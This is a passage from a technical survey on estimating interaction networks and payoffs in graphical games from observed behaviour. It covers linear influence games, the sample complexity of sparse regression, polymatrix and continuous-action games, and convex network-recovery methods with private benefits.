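Computing the score requires counting the game's equilibria. With 100 players there are about 10^30 profiles, and no known algorithm counts the equilibria of every linear influence game in a reasonable time. The count can also change abruptly when the influences change slightly. With zero thresholds and no influences, all 2^N profiles are equilibria, but if every pair of players has a mutual influence of 0.001, only two are. Methods that improve a solution in small steps therefore have no gradient to follow.

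Exact maximisation would be easy if any set of profiles could be the equilibria. The analyst would rank the observed profiles by frequency, then score the most frequent one, the two most frequent, and so on. Profiles that never occurred could be left out, because adding one would increase the share without increasing the coverage. But this procedure ignores payoffs and tends to overfit, or fit accidents of the sample. Checking whether some linear influence game has exactly a given set of equilibria is NP-hard. Honorio and Ortiz found 23,706 possible equilibrium sets for four-player linear influence games, and they recommend exhaustive search only for four or fewer players.

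For larger groups, the first step is to drop the share from the problem. When coverage c exceeds the share p, the score is provably less than −c ln p, by at most ln 2 (about 0.69). In the example with ten players, −c ln p is 5.6 and the exact score is 5.3. If p is tiny for all plausible games, a game with higher coverage will usually have a higher score.

Honorio and Ortiz argue that p is usually tiny. If each player's influences and threshold are drawn independently from distributions symmetric around zero, a given profile satisfies any one player with probability ½ and all N players with probability (½)^N. There are 2^N profiles, so a game has one equilibrium on average. If the influences and thresholds can only be +1 or −1, ties are possible, and the expected share of profiles that are equilibria is at most (¾)^N, or about 0.3% for 20 players. Real influences are unlikely to be independent,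 but the games that Honorio and Ortiz fitted to the votes of 100 senators still had only about 100,000 to a million equilibria among 2^100 profiles.

Maximising coverage alone would again select the game in which everyone is indifferent, since its coverage is 1. The second step avoids this by changing how each round is scored. Let z_i be player i's payoff in an observed round. The round is an equilibrium if no z_i is negative. Honorio and Ortiz replace this all-or-nothing test with a loss that falls as z_i rises, such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which support-vector machines (a standard classification method) use. At z = 0 the logistic loss is 0.69 and the hinge loss is 1, so both penalise indifference. Both losses are convex, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is also a global minimum.

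The methods combine the players' losses in two ways. The independent methods add them up, which splits the problem into N separate regressions, each predicting one player's choice from everyone else's. The simultaneous methods use a single loss for the whole round. In the logistic case this is ln(1 + Σ_i e^(−z_i)), and in the support-vector case it is the hinge loss of the player with the lowest payoff. If all three players in a round have payoffs of −2, the independent logistic losses add up to 6.4, while the simultaneous logistic loss is 3.1. One dissatisfied player is enough to rule out an equilibrium, so it makes sense for each additional one to add less to the loss. All four methods also include an ℓ1 penalty on the influences.

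Statisticians already used independent logistic regressions to fit Ising models, which describe correlated yes-or-no variables with pairwise weights and don't involve payoffs. In an Ising model, the weight between two variables must be the same in both directions, which separate regressions don't guarantee. Games don't require this symmetry, because two players can influence each other by different amounts.

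### Tests on simulated games

Honorio and Ortiz tested the methods on data from their own model, with links of strength +1 or −1 and thresholds of zero. They chose the penalty using a separate validation set and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions of profiles. They compared exhaustive search, Ising models, and smoothed versions of the likelihood and of coverage, which replace the all-or-nothing test with an S-shaped curve.

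| Players | True games | Rounds for fitting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One game with 4 equilibria and positive links | 50 | Convex methods and smoothed likelihood beat exhaustive search |
| 9 | One game with 16 equilibria and links of both signs | 50 | Convex methods had the lowest divergence and recovered the equilibria best |
| 20 | Random networks of different densities and signs | 10 to 300 | Convex methods did best, except in dense networks with only negative links |
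| 4 to 12 | Random networks of different densities and signs | 50 | Simultaneous logistic regression usually did best, but not in denser networks with only positive links |

The first two experiments used 50 repetitions at each of three values of q (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), and the others used 20 for each kind of network at q = 0.7. In the four-player game, every method recovered the equilibria perfectly at q = 0.9. Exhaustive search maximises the likelihood exactly, but it had a higher divergence than the convex methods because it overfitted. Simultaneous logistic regression had the lowest divergence of the four convex methods in the first three experiments.

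One exception in the table is the dense networks with only negative links. These had 1,092 equilibria on average, and the convex methods did much better when there were fewer than 20. The other exception is the denser networks with only positive links, which usually had just two equilibria, all +1 and all −1. The smoothed likelihood did best on these, which suggests that the share does matter in such games. But it still requires counting equilibria, and Honorio and Ortiz consider it impractical for more than 15 players.

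These tests favour the methods because the data came from the same model that the methods assume. In another experiment, Honorio and Ortiz mixed data from a game with data from an Ising model. They used four players in a chain and 50 rounds for fitting. The Ising model did considerably better when all the data came from an Ising model, and the game model did better when all the data came from equilibrium play with noise. The Ising model's performance also varied less across the mixtures.

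None of these experiments measures how many links the methods got right. In general, data of this kind cannot determine the links.

### Different networks with the same equilibria

With zero thresholds and positive links, three players in a line have just two equilibria, all +1 and all −1. Three players in a triangle have the same two, because anyone who disagrees with the other two wants to switch. For any q, each profile has the same probability in both games, so their likelihoods are equal on every dataset, however large.

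Honorio and Ortiz give similar examples with one-way influence, such as a chain in which player 1 influences player 2, who influences player 3. Of the 64 possible directed networks for three players with links of strength 1 and zero thresholds, 42 have exactly these two equilibria. Preferring sparse networks doesn't identify a single network, since nine of the 42 have two links and none has fewer.

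The same problem arises when a group is split into two hostile camps, with positive links within each camp and negative links between them. Vanelli and colleagues swap the labels +1 and −1 for one camp, which makes all the links positive. Each of the 42 networks therefore has a counterpart with two camps. For a given split, all the counterparts have the same two equilibria, in which the camps choose opposite actions.

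The strength of influence is also undetermined. Multiplying all of a player's incoming influences and that player's threshold by 10 leaves the equilibria unchanged.

A convex method still returns a single network, but that network may be poor evidence about the true one. Suppose the true network is the line and q is 0.9. Each of the two equilibria has probability 0.45, and the other six profiles have about 0.017 each. Swapping players doesn't change these probabilities, so logistic regression must estimate the same influence between every pair. With unlimited data and no penalty, that estimate is 1.65, so the estimated network is a triangle. Logistic regression would return the same triangle for any of the 42 networks.

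Honorio and Ortiz acknowledge this limit. They call two games equivalent if they have the same equilibria, and they aim to recover the equilibrium set, not the individual influences. When they show a network of senators, they warn that it doesn't establish who influences whom, and that testing this would take controlled experiments. They argue that the equilibrium set is enough for the problem that interests them, Irfan and Ortiz's problem of finding a small group whose choices leave only one equilibrium possible.

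That defence holds if the group's choices are part of an equilibrium, but it does not cover an outsider who forces someone to act against their interests. Suppose influence runs from player 1 to player 2 to player 3, everyone has chosen +1, and an outsider makes player 3 choose −1. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to change. If influence runs the other way, player 2 will follow player 3, and player 1 will follow player 2. Both networks have the same equilibria, so knowing the equilibrium set is not enough to predict what the intervention will do.

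Other assumptions about behaviour could make the data more informative. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would lose them more payoff, so the frequencies of different mistakes could provide evidence about payoffs. Honorio and Ortiz considered this model but knew of no method for estimating unknown payoffs in it, and doubted that the computation would be feasible. They also note that equilibria in which players randomise would distinguish some games that have the same pure-strategy equilibria.

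### Which equilibrium do the players choose?

Assuming that all equilibria are equally likely makes the likelihood simple, but people may favour one equilibrium out of habit or because its payoff is higher. Suppose two players in a coordination game choose (+1, +1) in 70% of rounds and (−1, −1) in 20%, and make different choices in the other 10%, split equally between the two possible profiles. The coordination game covers 90% of the rounds and scores 0.37. A game whose only equilibrium is (+1, +1) covers 70% but has a share of 0.25, and it scores 0.45. In the simplest game of this kind, both players prefer +1 and neither influences the other. The likelihood is therefore higher for the wrong equilibrium set, and more data of the same kind would widen the gap.

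Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014) explain in *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games* that when a game has several equilibria, the model doesn't make a unique prediction about the data. De Paula (2013) concludes in a survey, *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, that multiple equilibria don't necessarily prevent estimation and sometimes help identify the model, but that ignoring them can lead to a misspecified model.

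One response is to use only what the theory implies whichever equilibrium the players choose. These implications are often inequalities, an approach that Kline, Pakes and Tamer trace back at least to Paul Samuelson's work on consumer choice in 1938. For example, suppose two players influence each other with a strength of 1, and their thresholds vary independently from round to round, each uniformly between −2 and 2. A player with a threshold below −1 always chooses +1, and one with a threshold above 1 always chooses −1. A player with a threshold in between copies the other. Both players are copiers in 25% of rounds, and then (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are both equilibria. The theory therefore implies only that the probability of (+1, +1) is between 31% and 56%.

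Disagreement is more informative. It occurs only when one player has a threshold below −1 and the other has one above 1. This happens in 12.5% of rounds, however the players choose between equilibria. Without any influence, they would disagree in 50% of rounds. An analyst who knows how the thresholds vary and that influence is mutual can calculate its strength from the rate of disagreement. The calculation also assumes that the players know each other's thresholds. Borkovsky and colleagues warn that such assumptions about information can drive the results. Honorio and Ortiz consider the assumption reasonable for senators, because senators usually know by the time of a vote how the colleagues who matter to them will vote.

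Honorio and Ortiz also describe a version of their model in which some equilibria are more likely than others. Fitting it would require estimating those probabilities along with the game, which they expect to be NP-hard. In *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, Ghoshal and Honorio (2017) prove that independent logistic regression, one of the convex methods, works under a weaker assumption. Given enough rounds, it recovers the equilibrium set with high probability if every equilibrium is more likely than every non-equilibrium and every player strictly prefers their own choice in each equilibrium.

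The example with the 70% and 20% frequencies meets the first condition, since each non-equilibrium occurs in only 5% of rounds. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression gives an influence of about 2.0 in each direction and thresholds of about −0.6. The resulting game has the correct equilibria, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Here the convex approximation gives a better answer than the exact likelihood it replaces, because it uses how often each player's choice matches the other's and does not assume that the equilibria are equally common.

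The condition can fail when individual players make many mistakes. Suppose each of three players prefers −1 if both others choose +1, and prefers +1 otherwise. The equilibria are the three profiles with exactly one −1. If the players pick one of these at random and each player then switches actions by mistake with probability 0.4, the most common profile is all +1, which is not an equilibrium. It occurs in 14.4% of rounds, while each equilibrium occurs in 13.6%.

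Honorio and Ortiz's model keeps the thresholds the same in every round, which is a more basic problem for voting data. When most senators vote yes on one bill and no on the next, the change must be either a move between equilibria of one game or noise under the model, even though the second bill may simply be worse. Two senators who never influence each other but judge bills by similar standards would usually vote alike, and the method would estimate a positive influence between them. Honorio and Ortiz suggest letting influences and thresholds depend on the bill's topic, but leave this to future work.

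## How many observations do sparse regression methods need?

Sparse regression predicts each player's action from the other players' actions, with a sparsity penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The player's estimated neighbours are those with nonzero coefficients. Independent logistic regression, from the previous section, does this for yes-or-no choices.

Sparse regression can work with fewer rounds than players. The main danger is that an irrelevant player seems to matter by chance. Suppose everyone chooses +1 or −1 by flipping a coin each round. With 100 players, 67 rounds are enough to ensure a less than 5% chance that any of the other 99 agrees, or disagrees, with a given player at least 75% of the time. With 10,000 players, 104 rounds are enough. The chance of such a coincidence falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows only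 with the logarithm of the number of players.

Let d be the largest number of players who influence any one player. Below, O marks a sufficient number of rounds and Ω a necessary number. Both omit constant factors, which can be large.

### Logistic regression for yes-or-no choices

Honorio and Ortiz proposed the method, and Ghoshal and Honorio worked out how much data it needs, first in 2016 and then under broader assumptions in 2017. For each player, their version minimises the average logistic loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the influences and the threshold.

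The proof has three steps. First, with enough rounds, the slope and curvature of the average loss are close to their long-run values. Second, because the loss is convex, the estimates must then be close to the true influences and threshold, with absolute errors that sum to at most some number ε. Third, every action is +1 or −1, so these errors change the player's payoff by at most ε. If every player's payoff is above ε in every true equilibrium, these payoffs stay positive under the estimates, so every true equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the estimated game.

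The last step is the reason for the payoff condition that no player may be indifferent in an equilibrium. A player with a threshold of zero and two equally strong influencers who disagree has a payoff of exactly zero, so the slightest error in either influence could make that player want to switch.

Another condition concerns how similarly a player's influencers act. Ghoshal and Honorio measure this with D, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the influencers' actions. D is 1 if the influencers act independently and take each action equally often, and d if they always act alike. The loss must also have positive curvature in every direction, which it does if every profile has some chance of occurring.

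The 2016 analysis uses Honorio and Ortiz's model, in which the players reach an equilibrium with probability q. In 2017 Ghoshal and Honorio added a model in which players start from a random equilibrium and each then switches actions by mistake with probability below one half. They also extended the result to the broader condition from the previous section, that every equilibrium is more likely than every non-equilibrium.

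Their main result is that O(d² log N) rounds are enough to recover the equilibrium set and that any method needs Ω(d log N). The O(d² log N) rate holds only if D stays bounded as d grows. If q is fixed, D can be as large as d, and the rate becomes O(d⁴ log N). The table shows the growth for d = 3, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Published bound | Formula | 100 players | 10,000 players |
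|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any method | d log N | 14 | 28 |
| Sufficient if D stays bounded | d² log N | 41 | 83 |
| Sufficient if q is fixed | d⁴ log N | 373 | 746 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of players only doubles each figure. But a figure like 41 rounds is not a sound basis for planning a study. In simulations with q = 0.01, Ghoshal and Honorio measured sample sizes in a unit equal to about 111,000 rounds for 20 players with three influencers each. Exact recovery went from rare to very likely once the number of rounds passed a constant multiple of d² log N. The simulations test the effect of d, which was 1, 3 or 5, better than the effect of N, which ranged from 10 to 20, because their formula predicts an increase of only about 13% in the number of rounds needed over that range of N.

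All these results are about equilibria. Since many networks share the same equilibria, Ghoshal and Honorio don't claim to recover the links. They do claim that the estimated game has the same equilibria as the true one, but their printed proof shows only that it keeps every true equilibrium, not that it has no others. A game in which every player is always indifferent would also keep every true equilibrium. Ruling out false equilibria also requires a margin at the non-equilibria, so that in each one at least one player would gain clearly by switching.

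### Why fewer rounds cannot be enough

The lower bound comes from a family of games that are hard to tell apart. In each game, d of the N players are influential and have thresholds that make them always prefer −1. Every other player has a threshold of zero and an influence of −1 from each influential player, and so prefers +1. Each game has exactly one equilibrium, which identifies the influential players because only they play −1. With 100 players and d = 3, there are 161,700 such games.

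Now set q to 1/N. The equilibrium occurs about once in N rounds, and the other rounds are almost pure noise. Ghoshal and Honorio show that an average round then carries at most one bit of information about which game the players are in. The number of possible games is at least (N/d)^d, so identifying the right one takes a number of bits that grows like d log N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on any method. If the number of rounds is at most

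(d ln N − d ln d − 2 ln 2)/(2 ln 2),

every method picks the wrong game with probability at least one half. For d = 3, this makes six rounds too few for 100 players and 16 too few for 10,000.

### An error in the case of rare equilibria

According to the 2016 paper, regression needs fewer rounds when equilibria are rarer. Ghoshal and Honorio call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to the similarity of the players' actions. If the data contained only the profiles all +1 and all −1, every player's action would predict every other's perfectly, and no regression could tell who follows whom. Random profiles add the variation needed to tell the players apart.

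That effect is real, but the paper overstates it. It concludes that O(d log(dN)) rounds are enough even when q is as low as (M + 1)/2^N, where M is the number of equilibria. This cannot be right. With 20 players and one equilibrium, that q means the equilibrium would occur about once in 524,000 rounds and any other given profile about once in a million, so a few hundred rounds could not reveal which profile was the equilibrium. For this q and d = 3, the lower-bound argument gives a minimum of more than four million rounds, and that minimum roughly doubles with each extra player.

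The first step of the proof wrongly treats the slope of the loss at the true influences as almost zero when nearly all profiles are random. If all players choose uniformly at random, the loss is lowest where the influences are zero, so the slope at the true influences is not small. The 2017 paper has the same problem when it derives the d² log N rate for values of q close to the share of profiles that are equilibria. The proof of the d⁴ log N rate also uses this step, so it is incomplete without a further condition that keeps the slope small. The error doesn't affect the dependence on log N, which comes from a different part of the argument that rules out coincidences across many players.

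*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) derives much larger numbers for exact maximum likelihood. When d is small, O(dN log² N) rounds are enough to keep every true equilibrium, and O(dN³ log² N) are enough to exclude false ones as well. For d = 3 and 100 players, the formulas give about 6,400 and 64 million rounds, again without constants. The first bound also includes a factor that grows as equilibria become rarer and is at least (2M/q)². This minimum is about 20 for two equilibria and q = 0.9, but enormous for q near 2^(−N).

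Honorio also proves that Ω(dN log² N) rounds are necessary. This bound is high because the proof sets q so low that the equilibrium is only about twice as likely as any other profile. At a higher q, fewer rounds may be enough, so the bound need not contradict a sufficient number that grows with log N. Ghoshal and Honorio instead suggest that their numbers are smaller because they exclude games in which a player is indifferent at an equilibrium, but no player is indifferent at the equilibrium in the games Honorio's proof uses.

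### More than two actions

In a polymatrix game, each player chooses from up to m actions, such as yes, no and abstain. A player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each neighbour, plus a part that depends only on the player's own choice. For each neighbour, a table gives the player's payoff for every combination of their two choices. The tables can contain any numbers, so the analyst doesn't need a formula for the payoffs.

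*Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) extends logistic regression to these games. With three actions per player, each possible link has a table of nine coefficients. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty might set only some of them to zero, so the method uses a group penalty. It takes the square root of the sum of squared entries in each table, adds these up over all tables, and multiplies the total by λ. This tends to set a whole table to zero at once, which removes the link.

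They prove that O(m⁴d⁴ log(Nd)) rounds are sufficient for a slightly weaker kind of recovery, in which every equilibrium of the estimated game is an ε-equilibrium of the true one, and vice versa. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching. If each player's equilibrium choice in the true game beats the alternatives by more than ε, the method recovers the equilibria exactly. Going from two actions to three multiplies the upper bound by about five. Any method needs Ω(d log(Nm)) rounds.

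This theorem includes the condition that the earlier proofs left out. It allows the loss to have a slope ν at the true payoffs, since real choices need not follow the probabilities that logistic regression assumes. As the number of rounds grows, ε falls towards a multiple of ν rather than zero. The theorem also requires ν to be below C/(36m²(d + 1)²), where C is the smallest curvature of the loss. For d = 3 and two actions this bound is C/2304, which is demanding. C is positive only if the analyst first removes redundant entries from the tables, because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs against one choice by a neighbour doesn't affect what the player does.

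In simulations with 7 to 15 players and up to five neighbours each, the number of rounds needed grew like (d + 1)², more slowly than the d⁴ in the theorem. As with linear influence games, the theorem guarantees recovery of the equilibria but not of the links.

In 2016 Garg and Jaakkola restricted the network to a tree, which has no closed loops, but proved that the problem is still NP-hard. Their method looks for payoffs that make the observed choices better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, and it takes exponential time. It applies to tree-structured potential games, which Ghoshal and Honorio describe as a type of polymatrix game. A tree also leaves the links ambiguous, since the line of three has the same equilibria whichever player is in the middle. In 2017 Garg and Jaakkola turned to local aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends on the player's own action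 and on an aggregate of the neighbours' actions.

### Continuous actions

In the linear-quadratic game, the best response a_i = b_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j has the form of a regression equation, with the private benefit b_i as the error term. Ordinary regression gives the wrong answer because a player's private benefit also affects the neighbours' actions, which in turn affect the player's own action.

In the line of three players with β = 0.5 and independent private benefits that have a variance of 1, regressing player 1's action on the other two gives a coefficient of 0.8 for player 2, whose true influence is 0.5, and −0.2 for player 3, who has no link to player 1. More data would not correct these errors. A sparsity penalty can remove the false link. If the analyst minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, λ = 0.1 is just enough to set player 3's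 coefficient to zero, and player 2's falls to 0.65. But an analyst who doesn't know the network has no obvious way to choose that λ.

*Provable Computational and Statistical Guarantees for Efficient Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games* (Barik and Honorio, 2019) avoids the problem by leaving out private benefits. Each player's payoff falls as their action moves away from a weighted combination of their neighbours' actions. The data are equilibria with independent noise in each player's recorded action. An action can consist of several decisions, such as how a company divides its advertising budget between online auctions.

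This model is restrictive. In a stable linear-quadratic game without private benefits, the only equilibrium is for everyone to do nothing, so Barik and Honorio's method needs games with a continuum of equilibria. For example, if two players each want to match the other exactly, any pair of equal actions is an equilibrium.

With s decisions per player, O(s⁵d³ log(dNs)) rounds are sufficient to recover a game whose equilibria are ε-equilibria of the true one. If the influences are also strong enough, the method recovers the links. Unlike the results about equilibria in yes-or-no games, this theorem requires mutual incoherence. This means that when the analyst predicts an irrelevant player's action from the actions of the true influencers, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. An irrelevant player who exactly copies an influencer violates the condition, since no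 regression could tell the two apart.

Even with unlimited data, the theorem does not guarantee that the method will find every link. Noise in the neighbours' recorded actions biases the coefficients, so the theorem requires the penalty to stay above a level that depends on the noise and not on the number of rounds. For one decision per player, its conditions imply that the mean square of each neighbour's equilibrium action must be more than 47 times the noise variance. Below that threshold, the method may still find the links, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

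### Payoffs of unknown form

In *Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games*, Barik and Honorio (2020) assume no specific formula for the payoff, only that player i's payoff is a sum of reasonably smooth functions u_ij(a_i, a_j), one for each neighbour j. This weaker assumption requires the analyst to observe payoffs as well as actions. In their example, each producer in a market sets quantities for several products after looking at a few close competitors. The quantities are the producer's action, and its revenue is the payoff.

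To estimate an unknown function, they write it as a weighted sum of known basis functions ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on. Sines and cosines are a common choice, as in a Fourier series. Enough of them can approximate any smooth function closely, so the problem becomes one of finding the weights. The method keeps the first r basis functions for each possible neighbour and minimises

average of (observed payoff − Σ_j Σ_k w_jk ψ_k(a_i, a_j))² + λ Σ_j Σ_k |w_jk|,

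with a cap on the total size of the weights. Player j counts as a neighbour if any of the r weights w_jk is non-zero. With 100 players and ten basis functions, each player's regression has 990 weights to estimate, most of which should be zero.

Several assumptions replace the payoff formula:

- The weights on the omitted basis functions must form a convergent series, so that leaving them out does little harm.
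- The basis functions for the true neighbours must vary enough across rounds to separate their effects, and those for other players must satisfy mutual incoherence.
- The true weights must exceed a minimum size, which rises with λ and with d.
- The noise in the observed payoffs must have a mean of zero and few extreme values. In the model, it enters through the basis functions.

Under these assumptions, O(d³ log N) rounds are enough to recover the links. The method also recovers each payoff function, with an error that has two parts. The part from misestimating the weights shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the part from omitting basis functions shrinks as r grows. But the full bound on the number of rounds contains r³ log(rN), so doubling r multiplies the bound by more than eight.

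Private benefits also cause difficulty here. The term b_i a_i in the linear-quadratic payoff involves no neighbour, but the model has no separate term for it, so it has to be part of one of the pairwise functions. A basis function that depends only on a_i takes the same value whichever player j is paired with i, so the analyst cannot determine from the regression which pair it belongs to, and the incoherence condition fails. The analyst could leave such functions out, but would then have to measure each player's private payoff another way and subtract it.

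The guarantee therefore doesn't solve the problem of unknown payoffs for data like the village survey, which recorded what households had but not how much they gained from it. It suits settings where the payoff is something measurable, such as revenue. The calculation works for any sufficiently varied actions, whether or not they are in equilibrium. Equilibrium play could even make the task harder, because players who respond closely to one another produce correlated actions.

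A link estimated from payoffs also has a slightly different meaning from one estimated from actions. If a factory's pollution costs a fish farm a fixed amount per tonne, regardless of how much the farm produces, the farm's payoff depends on the factory but its best action doesn't. A payoff regression would find this link, but no method that uses only equilibrium actions could. Researchers could also use payoff data to distinguish the investment and information games of Galeotti and colleagues, which have the same equilibrium actions.

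## How does convex optimisation recover the network and private benefits together?

Leng and colleagues estimate the network and every private benefit in a single optimisation problem, without a record of payoffs. They assume the linear-quadratic game and take β as given. Of the two regression methods for continuous actions, one leaves out private benefits and the other needs a record of payoffs.

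### The objective and its constraints

Let A be the table of actions, with a row for each player and a column for each round, and let B be a table of the same shape for the private benefits. In an exact equilibrium, (I − βG)A = B. Leng and colleagues choose G and B to minimise

‖(I − βG)A − B‖² + θ₁‖G‖² + θ₂‖B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries and the analyst chooses the positive numbers θ₁ and θ₂. G must be symmetric, with zeros on its diagonal and no negative entries, and its entries must add up to N.

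The first term measures how far the actions are from an equilibrium. It can't identify the network on its own, because every network fits the actions if private benefits are unrestricted. The θ₂ term penalises large private benefits, which favours networks that can fit the actions without them. Since this penalty pulls private benefits towards zero, it makes sense to measure actions as deviations from their averages.

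Fixing the total link weight at N rules out the empty network. Because no link is negative, it also fixes the sum of absolute values, which an ℓ1 penalty would otherwise control. For a given total, ‖G‖² is smallest when all links are equally strong, so a larger θ₁ spreads the weight over more pairs. One drawback is that the method always returns a network of total weight N, even if the players ignore one another.

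The problem is convex because A and β are known, which makes the expression inside the first term linear in the unknown entries of G and B, so its square is convex. The two penalties are also convex, and the constraints are linear. Standard solvers for quadratic programs can therefore find the best solution, and with positive θ₁ and θ₂ there is only one. This uniqueness comes from the penalties and doesn't mean that the data determine the network.

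### The version with homophily

The θ₂ term treats private benefits as unrelated to the network. For cases where linked players have similar private benefits, Leng and colleagues replace it with θ₂ times the sum, over all rounds and all pairs of players, of

G_ij (b_i − b_j)².

The optimisation now penalises a link between two players if their private benefits differ. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) inferred networks by assuming that observed values vary smoothly from neighbour to neighbour. Here the same assumption applies to private benefits, which the analyst doesn't observe.

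This version is not jointly convex, because the new term multiplies an unknown link by an unknown squared difference. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint between two points than at both of them. Suppose a link has strength g and the two private benefits differ by x, so the new term is gx². It is 0 at g = 0, x = 2 and at g = 2, x = 0, but 1 at the midpoint, g = 1, x = 1.

With either unknown held fixed, however, the problem is convex in the other. Leng and colleagues start from random private benefits, find the best network for them, then find the best private benefits for that network, and repeat. The second step has an explicit solution,

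B = (I + θ₂L)⁻¹(I − βG)A,

where L, the graph Laplacian, has each player's total link strength on its diagonal and −G_ij elsewhere. Multiplying by (I + θ₂L)⁻¹ pulls each player's private benefit towards those of the player's neighbours. The algorithm stops when the objective changes by less than 0.0001 or after a set number of repetitions. Neither step can raise the objective, but the result may depend on the random start and need not be the best solution overall.

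### Eliminating the private benefits

The first version is easier to understand if we solve for the private benefits before the network. The following analysis is new and is not in Leng and colleagues' paper.

For any given G, the best choice of B is (I − βG)A divided by 1 + θ₂. Substituting this into the objective and rescaling leaves a problem in G alone, which is to minimise

‖(I − βG)A‖² + μ‖G‖², with μ = θ₁(1 + θ₂)/θ₂.

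This is a least-squares regression of each player's action on the neighbours' actions, with a squared penalty on the links. The estimated private benefits are the residuals, all shrunk by the same factor. If θ₂ is 0.1, each estimated private benefit is the residual divided by 1.1. The method treats the rest of the residual as a departure from equilibrium, but the actions don't determine how to split the residual between private benefit and departure.

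The two penalties therefore affect the estimated network only through μ. When θ₂ is small, μ is close to θ₁/θ₂. This explains why, in Leng and colleagues' simulations, a certain ratio of θ₁ to θ₂ gave the best results as long as θ₁ was below about 100. Above that, the AUC hardly changed. A very large μ makes all links almost equal, and raising it further shrinks the remaining differences without changing the order of the links.

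Leng and colleagues point out that their method estimates the whole network at once, whereas Barik and Honorio's estimates each player's neighbours separately. But without the private benefits, the objective is a sum of separate regressions, one for each player, connected only by the symmetry of G and its fixed total.

### The missing log-determinant

If private benefits are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², maximum likelihood leads to a similar problem. For a known σ, it minimises

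‖(I − βG)A‖² − 2Kσ² ln det(I − βG).

The determinant, det, is the factor by which a matrix scales volumes. It appears because the likelihood is defined over the actions, while the Gaussian assumption is about the private benefits, and I − βG converts actions into benefits. Least squares omits the determinant.

The omission matters because ordinary regression is misleading when players influence each other, as the previous section showed. In the earlier example, two players influence each other with a strength of 0.5, but regressing each action on the other gives 0.8. Adding the log-determinant moves the minimum to the correct value of 0.5.

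*On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (Ng, Ghassami and Zhang, 2020) proves that the log-determinant term is zero when influence never runs in a circle. It also shows that least squares adds a false return link if the analyst doesn't rule out circles in advance. In its two-variable case, with a one-way influence of 0.8 and inputs of equal variance, least squares finds the 0.8 but adds an influence of about 0.49 in the other direction. In Leng and colleagues' model every link is mutual, so the term is zero only for an empty network.

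Economists have met the same problem in spatial autoregressions. These models have the same equilibrium equation, but the network is usually known and only the strength of influence has to be estimated. Lee (2002), in *Consistency and Efficiency of Least Squares Estimation*, confirms that least squares gives the wrong answer for a wide class of these models, even with unlimited data. But he proves that it can converge to the right answer when a significant share of the population influences each unit.

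A series expansion suggests why, and also shows what the θ₁ penalty does:

−2 ln det(I − βG) = β²‖G‖² + (2/3)β³ tr(G³) + ⋯.

Here tr(G³), the sum of the diagonal entries of G³, measures the triangles in the network, and later terms measure longer loops. If each player is influenced through many weak links, the sum of the squared link weights is small, and so is the omitted term. If each player has few neighbours, the θ₁ penalty can partly replace the omitted term, because the leading part of that term's expansion is also a multiple of ‖G‖². The penalty matches this leading part when μ = Kσ²β². The remaining terms become important as the spectral radius of βG approaches 1.

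When β is correct, the fixed total prevents least squares from inflating every influence, and the error can be small. For the line of three players, the method recovers the network exactly from unlimited data if μ is at most Kσ²β². For a line of four with true influences of 0.5 and no θ₁ penalty, it finds the right three links but estimates their influences as 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48. It overestimates the middle link because, without the log-determinant, the fit improves when weight moves to pairs whose actions respond most to each other's private benefits.

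The problem would remain convex with the log-determinant included, because −ln det(I − βG) is convex in G wherever all eigenvalues of I − βG are positive, as they are in every stable game. An analyst who knows σ and the sign of β could also treat the product βG as a single unknown instead of supplying β. With enough rounds and no other restrictions, the solution is the matrix square root from the section on identification.

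### Choosing β

Choosing the β that fits best makes least squares overstate the influence, as in the example with two players. The table gives results for the line of three, rescaled as before to a total weight of 3, with unlimited data, private benefits of variance 1 and no θ₁ penalty.

| β supplied | Links 1–2 and 2–3 | Link 1–3 | Squared residuals per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (true) | 0.75 each | 0 | 3.0 |
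| 0.89 | 0.75 each | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 each | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| −0.67 | 0 | 1.50 | 30.0 |

The residuals are smallest at β = 0.89, not at the true value, but any β above 0 and up to 1 gives the correct network. A false link appears only when β exceeds 1.

A wrong sign is much worse. With β = −0.67, the estimated network consists of a single link between players 1 and 3, the only pair with no link in the true network. To see why, let S_ij be the average product of players i and j's actions. The sum of squared residuals per round is

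Σ_i S_ii − 2β Σ_ij G_ij S_ij + β² Σ_i Σ_jk G_ij G_ik S_jk.

When β is small, the middle term determines where the weight goes. Links go to the pairs whose actions move together most if β is positive, and least if it is negative. The last term discourages giving a player two neighbours whose actions duplicate each other, which a plain ranking by covariance can't do. In this example the analyst would notice the wrong sign from the poor fit, since the residuals are larger than the 13 that an empty network would leave.

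Leng and colleagues treated β as a tuning parameter for their real data, which included the Indian village. For the village, they searched from −3 to 3, and the homophily version agreed best with the reported friendships at β = 2.6. That value can't be a peer-effect strength in a stable game. If the entries of a symmetric, non-negative G add up to N, its largest eigenvalue is at least 1, so the spectral radius of βG is at least 2.6. The constraints don't require stability, and without the log-determinant the objective has no barrier against unstable networks.

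### Correlation and the graphical lasso

Leng and colleagues compare their algorithms with two simpler methods that don't model a game. One scores each pair of players by the correlation between their actions, on the assumption that linked players act more alike than unlinked ones.

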